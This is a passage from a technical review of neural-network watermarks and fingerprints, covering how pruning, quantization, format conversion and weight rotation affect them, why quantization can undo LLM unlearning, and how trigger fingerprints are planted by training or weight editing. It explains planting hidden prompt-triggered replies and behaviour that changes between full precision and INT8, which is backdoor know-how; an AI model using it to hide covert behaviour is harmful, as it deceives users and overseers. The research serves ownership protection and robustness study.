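Magnitude and random pruning are easy to run and compare because they need no images and the experimenter has only one number to choose. Uchida and colleagues used magnitude pruning in 2017, and Yang and colleagues cite that work as the source of their pruning test. Both methods also resemble what an ordinary user might do to shrink a classifier, so they are a fair test of accidental damage to a watermark.

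Fine-pruning involves more decisions, since the experimenter must choose the clean images, the layers to prune, the number of neurons to remove and how long to retrain. An attack may fail only because one of those choices was poor. Researchers testing their own watermark also have little incentive to spend weeks tuning an attack that could break it.

A more principled reason is that an attacker may not have suitable data. Liu and colleagues make this objection to the regularisation attack, which assumed the attacker had as many images as the owner. The objection is weaker against attacks that use a fifth of the training set.

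Lack of data also doesn't explain why many authors leave out activation-based pruning. Sun and colleagues gave the attacker 5,000 labelled images for their fine-tuning test but pruned only by weight size. Choi and colleagues ran 17 attacks, several of which retrain the classifier, but did not include fine-pruning. Both attackers already had the images needed to find the least active neurons.

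## How rounding weights affects a watermark

Unlike magnitude pruning, quantization changes nearly every weight, usually by a small amount. This has little effect on a signature that the owner reads by adding up many weights, because the rounding errors largely cancel. A mark that depends on a small change to a single weight can disappear when weights are rounded to 4 bits. The effect on marks in a model's behaviour is harder to predict, because changes in behaviour aren't always proportional to the size of the rounding errors.

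### Rounding error in a sum of many weights

Suppose the weights lie evenly spread between neighbouring levels of the grid, which are one step, Δ, apart. The rounding error e is then equally likely to take any value from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, so it averages zero and its variance is

(1/Δ) ∫ e² de, from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, = Δ²/12

The typical rounding error, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, is about 0.29 of a step. For weights between −0.4 and 0.4, a step is about 0.053 at 4 bits, so the typical error is about 0.015. At 8 bits, a step is about 0.003 and the typical error is about 0.0009.

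Rounding changes the sum behind each signature bit by the total of each weight's rounding error times its key number. If the key numbers are random with variance 1, this change is typically about Δ√(n/12) for n weights and a rounding step of Δ. It grows with the square root of n, while the contribution of a mark that pushes every product in the same direction grows in proportion to n. LineageMark, by Zhang and colleagues, relies on this difference, so later changes to the weights affect each bit only as statistical noise.

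In the layer that Uchida and colleagues marked, averaging the 64 filters reduces the typical error from 4-bit rounding from 0.015 to 0.0019. Adding up 576 of these averages makes the total error about 24 times larger, or 0.046. This is tiny compared with the sums, which were typically at least 7 away from zero. Even if the weights covered a range ten times wider, rounding to 4 bits would hardly affect the signature.

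### An edit smaller than the step

Suppose watermarking a model raises a weight from 0.13 to 0.14. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.133, so the edit vanishes. At 8 bits, they round to 0.1302 and 0.1396, so most of the edit remains.

Some 4-bit weights do change, though. Every weight between about 0.107 and 0.160 rounds to 0.133. A weight of 0.155 that rises to 0.165 crosses the upper boundary and rounds to 0.187, a whole step higher. If the weights are evenly spread, the share that cross a boundary is the size of the edit divided by the step size, here 0.01/0.0533, or 19%.

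| | 4 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.0533 | 0.0031 |
| Weights that don't move | 81% | 0% |
| Weights that move | 19%, by one step | 81% by three steps, 19% by four |
| Average change | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At 4 bits, about 19% of the edited weights would move by 0.0533 each, so the average change is still the original 0.01. Among 10,000 edited weights, about 1,875 would move, give or take 40, which would keep the average within a few percent of 0.01. An owner who still has the original weights could detect the rise from about 60 rounded weights, which would put the average five standard errors above zero.

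A mark that uses one weight per bit has no such protection. If the owner records a bit by raising a single weight by 0.01, 4-bit rounding erases it about four times in five. An edit larger than the step would survive, but it would have the same drawbacks as the concentrated marks that Uchida and colleagues tried.

A bit stored in the sign of a weight is more likely to survive rounding than one stored in a small change to its value. *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022) reports that its signature survives quantization and attributes this to rounding preserving the weights' signs. Rounding does preserve the signs of weights well away from zero, but it can flip the sign of a weight near zero, depending on where the quantization levels fall. For example, if the weights run from −0.4 to 0.38, the two 4-bit levels nearest zero are −0.036 and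 0.016, so a weight of −0.005 rounds to 0.016 and changes sign.

### Where the assumption breaks down

These calculations assume that weights are spread evenly within each step. This is a good approximation when the step is no wider than the typical spread of the weights, which is usually true at 4 bits or more, but it can be badly wrong at 2 bits. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the step is 0.267. If zero is one of the levels, more than 99% of the weights become zero and only about 12% of the average edit remains. If zero is instead the boundary between two levels, many weights are close to it, and rounding roughly doubles the average edit.

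GPTQ departs from the assumption in another way, because it shifts some weights to compensate for the rounding of others. A weight can therefore end up more than half a step from its original value, and the errors are no longer independent. For a signature with a random key, the noise in each sum still depends on the total squared error, as long as the errors are unrelated to the key. GPTQ may increase that total somewhat, because it minimises the error in the output rather than in the weights.

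Behavioural watermarks are more vulnerable to rounding, because GPTQ can push error into directions that its calibration text rarely uses, and a planted reply might depend on those directions.

### When quantization restores forgotten knowledge

The clearest evidence that rounding can undo small edits comes from *unlearning*, training a finished model to forget particular material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the material they were trained to forget at full precision, and 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

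In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to make models forget the Harry Potter novels. They used gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the correct next word less likely, and negative preference optimization (NPO), a more controlled version of gradient ascent. To preserve other knowledge, they combined each method with either ordinary training on related text or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that text. The table shows how closely each model reproduced passages from the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

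| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO, with penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, with training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Quantizing to 4 bits, but not to 8, brought the novels back in models that had only learned to suppress them. Quantization had no such effect on the model that had never seen the novels.

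Zhang and colleagues explain this by the size of the edits. Unlearning uses small learning rates, typically 0.00001 or less, compared with a peak of 0.0003 when Meta trained Llama 3 8B. Most weights therefore round to the same level before and after unlearning, and the quantized model is close to a quantized copy of the original. Several later papers adopt this explanation. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, state that an edit disappears exactly when the old and new weights round to the same level. *QUAIL* (2026) emphasises edits smaller than half a step, which disappear at least half the time under the even-spread assumption.

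This can't be the whole explanation. The few weights that cross a rounding boundary move a full step, so the average edit survives, as in the example above. If forgetting depended on the weights in the same way a signature does, the forgetting should have survived too.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer a different account. They argue that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region where it has forgotten the material, and that rounding knocks it out. For a set of rounding errors e, a loss L that measures how well the model has forgotten changes by approximately

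ΔL ≈ gᵀe + ½ eᵀHe

where g is the slope of the loss and H its curvature. The first term behaves like the noise in a signature, and its positive and negative errors tend to cancel. The second depends on squared errors, which don't cancel. If the errors are independent, it averages Δ²/24 times the total curvature. Because the 4-bit step is 17 times the 8-bit step, this term is 289 times larger at 4 bits, which could explain why 8-bit quantization did so little.

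Their plots of the two losses around an unlearned model support this, since the loss for the forgotten material curves much more sharply than the loss for the rest. But curvature alone doesn't explain why the quantized models end up so close to the original. On a set of news articles, the model unlearned by gradient ascent with the penalty scored 33.8 at 4 bits, compared with 34.2 for the original. The scores are probably this close because quantization rounds most weights to their old levels.

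Compensating for rounding errors did not help. On the same articles, the unlearned model scored 14.1 before quantization, 33.2 with GPTQ, and 33.7 with AWQ. Both methods used general calibration text, so neither was optimized to preserve the forgetting.

Later methods have reduced the problem, in several ways:

- **Larger edits.** Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and changed only the parts of the model most relevant to the novels. The 4-bit score for gradient ascent with the penalty fell from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score for related knowledge that the model was meant to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.
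- **Concentrated edits.** *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) blames small changes spread across all the weights and puts the changes in low-rank adapters instead. Ranjan and colleagues change only selected layers and report less recovery at both 8 and 4 bits than with competing methods.
- **Flatter solutions.** Wang and colleagues simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning, and update only some layers. On the news articles, this lowered the 4-bit score from 33.8 to 22.2 with simple rounding and from 33.2 to 23.5 with GPTQ. Both are still well above the full-precision score of 14.1.

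Two other unlearning methods held up well, though they weren't designed with rounding in mind. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised the score for reproducing the news articles by 4.7 points, to 5.8, and left the score for the novels below 1. *KUDA* (2026), which alters the model's internal representation of the unwanted material, found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits.

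Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can undo unlearning while the model otherwise works normally. It might also undo a watermark added through brief, gentle fine-tuning, which changes the weights in much the same way as unlearning. However, unlearning suppresses something the model already knows, while a watermark adds something new. A planted reply that the model gives with high confidence may also tolerate more rounding error than the suppression of a memory does. The unlearning results don't show how often rounding removes watermarks.

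### Classifiers at decreasing precision

*Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed sweep of bit depths for a trigger-set watermark. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. One of the 100 participants planted the watermark by adding trigger images to its data and enlarging its updates to the model. Each trigger was a black image with patches of noise in secret positions, and the number of patches determined the planted label. The owner trained with 100 triggers and checked the watermark with 1,000 images made from the same key.

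Yang and colleagues tested two networks, the small LeNet and the larger VGG, on two data sets, with three ways of dividing the data among participants. They rounded the weights in every layer of the resulting 12 models to evenly spaced values, from 8 bits down to 2. The table shows ordinary accuracy, then trigger accuracy, for the four models trained on evenly divided data.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
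|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.3% / 100% | 99.3% / 100% | 99.0% / 98.8% | 98.0% / 99.9% |
| VGG, MNIST | 99.5% / 100% | 99.5% / 100% | 99.5% / 100% | 11.4% / 10.0% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 66.7% / 99.8% | 65.6% / 99.9% | 63.2% / 94.9% | 16.7% / 14.0% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% / 99.7% | 79.8% / 99.7% | 64.2% / 78.7% | 10.0% / 10.0% |

None of the 12 models lost its watermark to quantization while remaining usable. At 4 bits, all 12 kept at least 98% trigger accuracy and lost no more than 1.5 points of ordinary accuracy compared with 8 bits. At 2 bits, eight models became unusable, with ordinary accuracy between 10% and 32% and trigger accuracy below 42%. The other four still worked and kept at least 88% of their triggers.

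The patches have to be large enough for the network to learn reliably. With 2×2-pixel patches, LeNet's trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 3 bits was 46.8%, compared with 94.9% with 8×8 patches. Ordinary accuracy was also much lower with the smaller patches, at 45.1%.

Kallas and Furon tested ROSE, their own trigger-set mark, with three standard formats. Two store the weights as integers and the third as 16-bit floating-point numbers. One of the integer formats makes the model four times smaller, which corresponds to 8 bits per weight. None of the formats noticeably affected accuracy or the mark. In the weakest case, 33 of 40 triggers (82.5%) still worked, and a random key would do that well with a probability of about 1 in 2^86. The tests did not go below 8 bits, so they don't show at what lower precision the mark and the classifier fail.

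*ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a watermark by rounding the model's weights from 16 bits down to 1. The watermark's triggers are ordinary images put through a mild form of JPEG compression, all with the same planted label. On CIFAR-10, the watermark lasted until 2 bits, while most of the six rival watermarks failed at 3 or 4.

The rival marks' results may be more worrying than those from the federated-learning study. Other CIFAR-10 classifiers work well at 4 bits, and DeepTracer's was still 76.4% accurate at 3, so some of the rival marks may have failed while their classifiers still worked. But the rivals included Adi's abstract images and the noise mark, and Choi and colleagues found that quantization removed neither. Differences in training could explain the disagreement. An independent comparison would be more reliable, since the papers proposing a new mark also train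 the rival versions.

An owner learns little from testing a watermark at very low precision if the rounding also ruins the model. *WaterMAS* (2024) could still read its watermark at 4 and 2 bits, but the marked networks sometimes performed very poorly at that precision.

### Is quantization milder than pruning?

In 2017, Uchida and colleagues wrote that quantization has less impact than pruning, but they tested only pruning. The table uses the calculations above to compare the two for a signature, assuming that the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 and that the rounding grid runs from −0.4 to 0.4. It gives the squared rounding error as a share of the total squared weight, and the magnitude pruning rate that would cause the same error.

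| Precision | Squared error | Equivalent pruning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.008% | 5% |
| 4 bits | 2.4% | 35% |
| 3 bits | 11% | 57% |

By this measure, Uchida and colleagues were right about ordinary settings. Rounding to 8 bits does about as much damage as pruning 5% of the weights, and even rounding to 4 bits does less damage than pruning half of them. Rounding to 2 bits is equivalent to pruning about 90%. A few unusually large weights would increase all of these errors by widening the rounding grid. Using a separate grid for each small block of weights would reduce them.

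The federated-learning study also pruned the same models, smallest weights first, so pruning and rounding can be compared for trigger sets too. On CIFAR-10, 50% pruning and 3-bit rounding happened to reduce accuracy by similar amounts. The table again lists ordinary accuracy, then trigger accuracy. In the "skewed" split, participants had different mixes of classes, and in the "two-class" split, each participant had images from at most two classes.

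| Model and data split | 50% pruning | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, even | 64.1% / 98.1% | 63.2% / 94.9% |
| LeNet, skewed | 63.2% / 99.6% | 61.4% / 95.3% |
| LeNet, two-class | 52.7% / 88.8% | 53.1% / 92.5% |
| VGG, even | 68.3% / 87.9% | 64.2% / 78.7% |
| VGG, skewed | 74.3% / 100% | 73.3% / 99.1% |
| VGG, two-class | 60.9% / 77.9% | 64.2% / 88.6% |

In every row, the compression that harmed the classifier less also harmed the watermark less. Quantization therefore seems milder mainly because people usually stop at 8 or 4 bits, where it does little damage to either.

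One MNIST model, the VGG network trained on the two-class split, is an exception. After 45% pruning, it was 92.0% accurate, but its trigger accuracy was only 66.9%. With its weights rounded to 2 bits instead, it was 89.8% accurate and its trigger accuracy was 88.4%. At 50% pruning, trigger accuracy fell to 19.1%. Yang and colleagues dismiss that result because, they write, ordinary accuracy also fell to about 20%, but their table gives 78.6%. That is still an 18-point loss, too large for the attack to count as successful under either of the usual limits. However, pruning damaged the watermark faster than it damaged the classifier.

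An image generator gave the opposite result. *The Stable Signature* (2023) trains the last part of a generator so that every image carries a 48-bit mark. Rounding the weights to 4 bits left 99% of the mark's bits correct, compared with 95% after 60% pruning. But by the time the figure fell below 98%, quantization had reduced image fidelity to under 25 decibels, and pruning had reduced it to under 20, which is visibly worse. For the same damage to the mark, an attacker who used quantization would keep a somewhat better generator.

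## Converting models between number types and file formats

Moving a model to a different file format does not by itself damage a watermark, but "converting" also refers to other operations that software often performs at the same time. Some of these lose information. Others move, rescale or mix the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so an owner who reads a signature from the usual positions may get the wrong bits.

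| Operation | Effect on the weights | Effect on behaviour | What the owner must do before reading a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the container | None, apart from names and order | None | Find each tensor and restore its order |
| FP16 or BF16 to FP32 | None | None | Nothing |
| FP32 to FP16 or BF16 | Very slight rounding | Usually negligible | Nothing |
| Quantizing in blocks | Rounding | Small at 8 bits, often severe at 2 | Multiply the stored integers by their scales |
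| Joining tensors | None | None | Split them again |
| Folding in scale factors | Rescales them | None | Divide the factors out |
| Rotating | Mixes them together | None | Estimate the rotation and reverse it |

Safetensors and GGUF files store named tensors, while ONNX files also describe the network's operations. Copying the same numbers between file formats is lossless, but the converter may rearrange them. For example, llama.cpp reorders rows of the query and key matrices when it converts Llama models from Hugging Face's layout to GGUF.

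**Number types.** FP32 uses 32 bits per number. FP16 and BF16 use 16, but FP16 keeps more significant digits and BF16 covers a wider range. Rounding from FP32 changes all but the tiniest weights by at most 0.05% in FP16 and 0.4% in BF16. An edit that raises a weight from 0.13 to 0.1301 disappears in BF16, where both values round to 0.1299, but remains in FP16. Converting BF16 to FP16 is exact for weights between about 0.000008 and 65,000 in size, and smaller ones can lose digits or become zero.

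GGUF files usually contain quantized weights, with a separate scale for each small block of weights. *PRISM* (2026) lists the types that publishers typically offer, from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, where the digit gives the approximate number of bits per weight. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) says that the GGUF versions of that Polish language model keep the embeddings and the final output layer in FP16. A mark in the embedding matrix, such as the one Guo and colleagues proposed, would be almost unchanged by that conversion.

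Expanding a quantized file back to full size is convenient for an owner, who can then read a signature from it as from any other model, but it doesn't remove the rounding errors from the weights. *Hugging Face Transformers, 이제 GGUF 가중치도 지원하여 바로 불러와 실행 가능* (2026), a Korean introduction to a software update, explains that Hugging Face's Transformers library has expanded GGUF files this way since 2024 and can now also run them in compressed form.

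Software that prepares a network for use often merges steps to save time. In image classifiers, it commonly folds batch normalization, which rescales each filter's output, into the filter's weights by multiplying them by a factor. The classifier gives the same answers, but the filters no longer count equally in the averages from which Uchida and colleagues read their signature. If a filter's factor is negative, its weights enter the averages with their signs reversed.

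### Rescaling and rotation in a small layer

Some quantization methods rewrite a language model to make it easier to round. AWQ and SmoothQuant rescale channels, while QuaRot and SpinQuant rotate them. Both rewritings rely on simple identities:

W x = (W S)(S⁻¹ x)

W x = (W Rᵀ)(R x)

W holds the layer's weights and x its inputs. S multiplies each channel by a positive factor, and R is a rotation, so RᵀR is the identity. The software merges S⁻¹ or R into earlier parts of the network where it can.

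The table shows what happens to a layer with two inputs and two outputs if S doubles the first channel, or if R has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The signature bit uses the key numbers 1, 1, 1 and −1.

| | Original | Rescaled | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row of weights | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5 | −0.28, 0.46 |
| Second row of weights | −0.1, 0.3 | −0.2, 0.3 | −0.30, 0.10 |
| Inputs | 10, 1 | 5, 1 | 5.2, 8.6 |
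| Outputs | 2.5, −0.7 | 2.5, −0.7 | 2.5, −0.7 |
| Signature sum | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.22 |
| Signature bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rotation spreads the large first input over both channels, which makes the inputs easier to quantize but also flips the bit. Rescaling is less damaging to a signature because a positive factor never changes a weight's sign, though it can still flip a bit if it enlarges the weights that push the sum toward the wrong bit value.

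*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) found a similar difference in a mark that the owner reads from a model's output vectors. On CIFAR-100, randomly rotating those vectors left classification accuracy at 61.4% but raised the bit error rate to 51%, and the owner could not detect the mark in any of ten models. A mild, non-rotational distortion left the error rate at 3%. Quantizing the weights to 8 or 4 bits, or pruning half of them, did not prevent detection either. The attack rotated outputs rather than weights, but it had the same effect on a key that depends on each number's position.

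An exact rewriting does not affect a black-box mark, because the model still gives the same answer to every input. Only the rounding that follows can harm the mark. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* tested SpinQuant on four models that each carried a code identifying a customer. At 8 and 4 bits, the owner could recover every code symbol through queries alone. At 3 bits, the recovery rate was still at least 90.9%, and perplexity rose by 4% to 19%.

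### What the owner needs to undo a rewriting

To read a signature after someone has rewritten a model's weights, the owner generally needs the original weights, the rules for unpacking the quantized format, and a list of the ways the architecture allows weights to be rewritten.

Rescaling is the easier case. Many language models multiply each channel by a learned factor, called a gain, just before a layer. If AWQ doubles a channel's weights, it can halve the gain to keep their product the same. The owner can multiply the gains into the weights of both models and compare the results without knowing which scaling factors the software chose.

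For a rotation, the owner needs something to measure it against. In the small example, knowing that the input (10, 1) became (5.2, 8.6) is enough to work out the angle and turn the weights back. In a real model, the embedding matrix can play this role because it contains a vector for every token. The mixture-of-experts paper looks for the rotation Q that minimises

‖E₀Q − E_S‖²

where E₀ and E_S are the original and suspect embeddings. The solution comes from a standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition: if E₀ᵀE_S = UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ. With tens of thousands of tokens, the rounding errors in individual vectors should largely average out.

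Some rewritings are specific to attention heads. The paper's procedure first pairs up the heads using matrix products that these rewritings don't affect, then estimates the change within each head. The owner then subtracts the original weights and measures how much of each known watermark edit remains, from near 0 if the edit is absent to near 1 if it is present. In tests with common rewritings, the edits that belonged to a copy's code measured at least 0.996, and the others at most 0.001.

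Heavy rounding makes a rotation harder to undo. At 2 bits, the owner could read the full code from the weights after GPTQ, which doesn't rotate them, but only 2% to 34% of it after SpinQuant. However, the SpinQuant models were useless because their perplexity had risen more than tenfold.

Researchers working on image classifiers met the same problem earlier. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) proposed restoring the neurons' original order before reading the mark, and *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) noted that existing white-box marks were vulnerable to reordering or rescaling neurons. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) restores disguised networks to a standard form, then compares them with the clean weights, allowing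 for reordering and rescaling, to check the recovery. It finds that an ordinary extraction procedure can still give a correctly recovered network a poor score, because most procedures depend on the position of each weight. A low score on a converted model is therefore weak evidence that the mark is gone.

Another option is a watermark that needs no alignment. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) puts the watermark in frequency components of the filters, which change predictably when someone rescales or reorders the filters. In AlexNet classifiers trained on four data sets, the owner detected the watermark every time after the filters were randomly reordered. The design doesn't address rotations, which mix channels.

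*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a way to store a mark by rewriting a model's weights without changing its behaviour. For a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the mark is 64 bytes long in most versions of the method. An attacker, or a converter that happens to apply a similar rewriting, could overwrite the mark without harming the model.

### A mark that INT8 conversion switches off

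Owners usually want a watermark to survive quantization, but *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents one that quantization hides. The marked model outputs a message announcing the watermark when run in FP32 but produces normal answers in INT8. The design was meant to let people run a released model in INT8 while discouraging them from using or retraining the full-precision version.

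The method works because many FP32 values round to the same INT8 integer. *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024) describes this range of values as space for storing watermark information. To convert a weight w, the software computes 127w/C, where C is the largest weight in the row, and rounds the result to an integer. If C is 0.5, a weight of 0.13 gives 33.02, which rounds to 33, as does any other result between 32.5 and 33.5.

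Li and colleagues train the model to produce the message but keep each weight within 0.4 of its integer, which here means between 0.1283 and 0.1315. They also keep C fixed. If it rose to 0.52, the same weight of 0.13 would round to 32, and other integers in the row would change too. (Their printed formula limits each update with a maximum, though capping a change requires a minimum.)

They compared this *interval optimization* with two simpler methods. Direct training ignored the integers, while rollback reversed any update that changed an integer too much. The table shows how often each model gave the message in FP32 and a normal reply in INT8.

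| Method | GPT-Neo, message in FP32 | GPT-Neo, normal in INT8 | LLaMA, message in FP32 | LLaMA, normal in INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Rollback | 1% | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| Interval optimization | 100% | 100% | 81% | 100% |

GPT-Neo had 2.7 billion weights and LLaMA had 7 billion. Only interval optimization put the watermark in one version of the model and kept it out of the other. When Li and colleagues tried five inputs and counted the test as a success if at least one produced the message, the success rate for LLaMA rose to 100%.

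The watermark can also depend on a trigger in the prompt. When the trigger was a fixed, meaningless phrase, GPT-Neo in FP32 produced the watermark message for every test prompt with the phrase and for none without it. When the trigger was any Wikipedia text, the message appeared for 86% of the passages used in training but only 24% of new ones. Allowing five tries raised the rate for new passages to 72%, but also raised false alarms on other text from 2% to 11%.

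The mark did not last through further training. After training on the original texts, the version without a trigger fell to 0% and the triggered version to 8%. After training on other texts, they fell to 2% and 15%. The paper's introduction says the mark would be hard to remove by further fine-tuning, but its results contradict this, and it lists easy erasure as its major limitation. Li and colleagues argue that more training might also harm the model, but they did not measure this.

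An attacker can remove the mark without training the model. Converting the model to INT8 hides the mark, and expanding the integers back to FP32 gives an unmarked model that anyone can train further. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't recover the original full-precision weights, but INT8 usually reduces accuracy so little that an attacker would have little need for them. Because the mark is designed to be hidden in INT8, it fails as proof of ownership while the model is still useful.

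In one published example, the original and marked versions of GPT-Neo gave different replies to the same prompt when run in INT8, which suggests that the separation may not always be perfect. Random word choice could explain the difference, but so could the parts of the model that LLM.int8(), the quantization method used, keeps at higher precision.

Li and colleagues tested only INT8 but expected other quantization methods to reveal the message too. That seems doubtful at 4 bits. The quantization step is about 18 times wider than in INT8, so if the weights are evenly spread, the watermark would move at most about 5% of them to a different level. The 4-bit model would be close to a quantized copy of the unmarked model, as happened with unlearning.

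The reverse version, in which the message appears after quantization, would be more useful for tracing quantized copies. Li and colleagues first planted the message in both the FP32 and INT8 forms of LLaMA, then trained the FP32 form to behave normally without changing the INT8 weights. A trigger produced the message 81% to 85% of the time in INT8, while the FP32 model answered normally at least 99% of the time. *Mind the Gap* (2025) exploits the difference between full-precision and GGUF weights in an attack, so the principle isn't limited to INT8.

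### Quantized copies and missing tests

GGUF files are a common way to run a language model on a personal computer. *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (Sun, 2026) says that the llama.cpp engine powers three popular local programs, Ollama, LM Studio and Jan. Delangue (2026), the head of Hugging Face, counted 176,000 public GGUF models on the site in May 2026. About 5,100 new ones appeared each month between October and February, and about 9,200 a month in March and April.

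Hugging Face hosted between 2.43 and 2.96 million public models during the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report on the site's figures. GGUF models therefore made up roughly 6% or 7% of the total. This share understates the number of quantized copies because it excludes other formats, and one GGUF entry often contains several files. The Bielik developers, for example, published their model in eight quantized formats, including GPTQ, AWQ and MLX.

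The number of models is a poor measure of usage, since 1.5% of the site's models accounted for 99.2% of downloads. But quantized copies are clearly not a fringe product. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as saying that the third-largest source of derivative models is Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train versions. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was also a quantized copy.

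Few watermarking papers seem to test the files that people download, and GGUF is the most obvious omission. Gloaguen and colleagues surveyed popular modifications before choosing their tests and named LLM.int8(), NF4, HQQ, GPTQ and AWQ, but not GGUF. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) simulates 8-bit quantization by rounding each weight matrix to a single grid and converting it back. A Q8_0 file has a separate scale for every 32 weights, so its rounding errors are usually smaller. The simulation is probably a harsher test than Q8_0, but it provides little evidence about 4-bit and smaller GGUF files.

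Low-bit GGUF files are harder to predict because publishers make them differently. The Bielik developers used Polish and English sample text to decide which weights to store most accurately, and another publisher might use different text or none. Two Q4_K_M files of the same model can therefore contain different weights, and a planted reply might survive in one but not the other.

Testing real files on a large scale is feasible. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of how quantization affects rare words, compared 216 GGUF files that Ollama and Unsloth made from 27 versions of small language models. It judged each file separately and called a file unusable if its accuracy on both of the study's tests fell to nearly zero. A watermark study could use the same files but would need a stricter limit, because a model can lose most of its usefulness long before its accuracy reaches zero.

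## Pruned and quantized language models with trigger fingerprints

Most trigger fingerprints survive quantization to 8 or 4 bits. Pruning results vary much more. Instructional Fingerprinting, for example, kept about 91% of its planted replies after 20% pruning in one paper and none after 5% pruning in another. The papers differed in how they planted the fingerprints, pruned the models and counted successes. Only one of the pruning tests includes measurements of how pruning affected the model itself, and the harm was considerable.

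### Planting replies by training and by editing

Researchers usually score a fingerprint by its success rate, the share of secret prompts that get the planted reply.

Instructional Fingerprinting, from 2024, trains a model to give the fingerprint replies. One version trains all the weights, another trains only the embeddings, and a third trains the embeddings together with an adapter, a small extra network that the owner keeps and reattaches for the check. Xu, Han and Xing (2025) point out in *EverTracer* that the adapter version requires access to the suspect model's weights. After further training, the adapter version kept nearly all its replies, while the version that trains all the weights kept about 40%. An owner can check the latter by queries alone.

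Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FPEdit*, edit selected weights directly instead. Their method treats part of each feed-forward layer as a lookup table. The layer first turns its input into a vector k, and a matrix W then turns k into an output Wk that pushes the model towards particular words. The owner searches for an output v* that makes the planted reply as likely as possible, then changes W so that the secret prompt produces it. For the first prompt, the formula for the change simplifies to

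Δ = (v* − Wk) kᵀP / (1 + kᵀPk)

where P removes the directions that ordinary text uses. The edit therefore has almost no effect on ordinary inputs. If kᵀPk is 9, it moves the output nine-tenths of the way to v*.

FPEdit edits five or six layers of a model to plant ten short pairs of prompts and responses in capital letters, such as "TAXONOMIC GENUS" with the response "CANIS". This takes under two minutes on one processor for a model with 7 billion weights. The prompts look more like normal text than the jumbled characters of Instructional Fingerprinting, so a filter for strange inputs is less likely to block them.

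Three later methods change what the owner plants or how:

- **MCEdit**, from Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *From Construction to Injection*, gives each prompt five acceptable replies. It also trains each planted word to beat its strongest rival by a fixed margin. A margin of 1 in log-probability makes the planted word about 2.7 times as likely as the rival.
- **SimPrint**, from Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, spreads an eight-letter owner name over 192 factual questions with two possible answers each. The owner edits one layer so that the model gives the other answer to about half of them. Which questions to edit, and which answer stands for 1, is secret.
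- **Prompt2Fingerprint**, from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, trains a separate network that reads a description of the prompt and reply and produces the weight changes in one pass. An owner with a thousand customers can then give each a different fingerprint without a thousand training runs.

Fingerprints added by editing may be vulnerable to compression, because FPEdit and SimPrint make their changes in directions that ordinary text rarely uses, and GPTQ may do little to preserve those directions. But a planted reply survives any damage that leaves it more likely than the alternative replies.

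### Exact matches and statistical scores

A success rate of 15% may be good evidence or nearly worthless, depending on what an unmarked model would score.

| Fingerprint | What counts as a success | Expected from an unmarked model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting, FPEdit | The reply matches or begins with the planted text | Close to 0% of prompts |
| SimPrint | The answers decode to the exact owner name | Almost never |
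| Prompt2Fingerprint | The replies are significantly closer to the planted text (p < 0.05) | About 5% of fingerprints, if the test is well calibrated |
| EverTracer | The model appears to remember a text better than 95% of unseen texts | About 5% of texts |
| PROSE | More than 22 of 100 answers have a planted structure | Less than 0.1% of models |

SimPrint's rule is strict about the final name but tolerates errors in the answers. The 192 answers form 24 bytes, of which 8 carry the name and 16 are for error correction. Decoding works if

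2e + r ≤ 16

where e is the number of wrong bytes and r the number the owner knows to be unreadable, for instance because the model refused to answer. The owner can therefore recover the name with 8 wrong bytes or 16 unreadable ones. Hong and colleagues put the chance of an unrelated model passing at about 2 in 10^33, assuming that its bytes are random.

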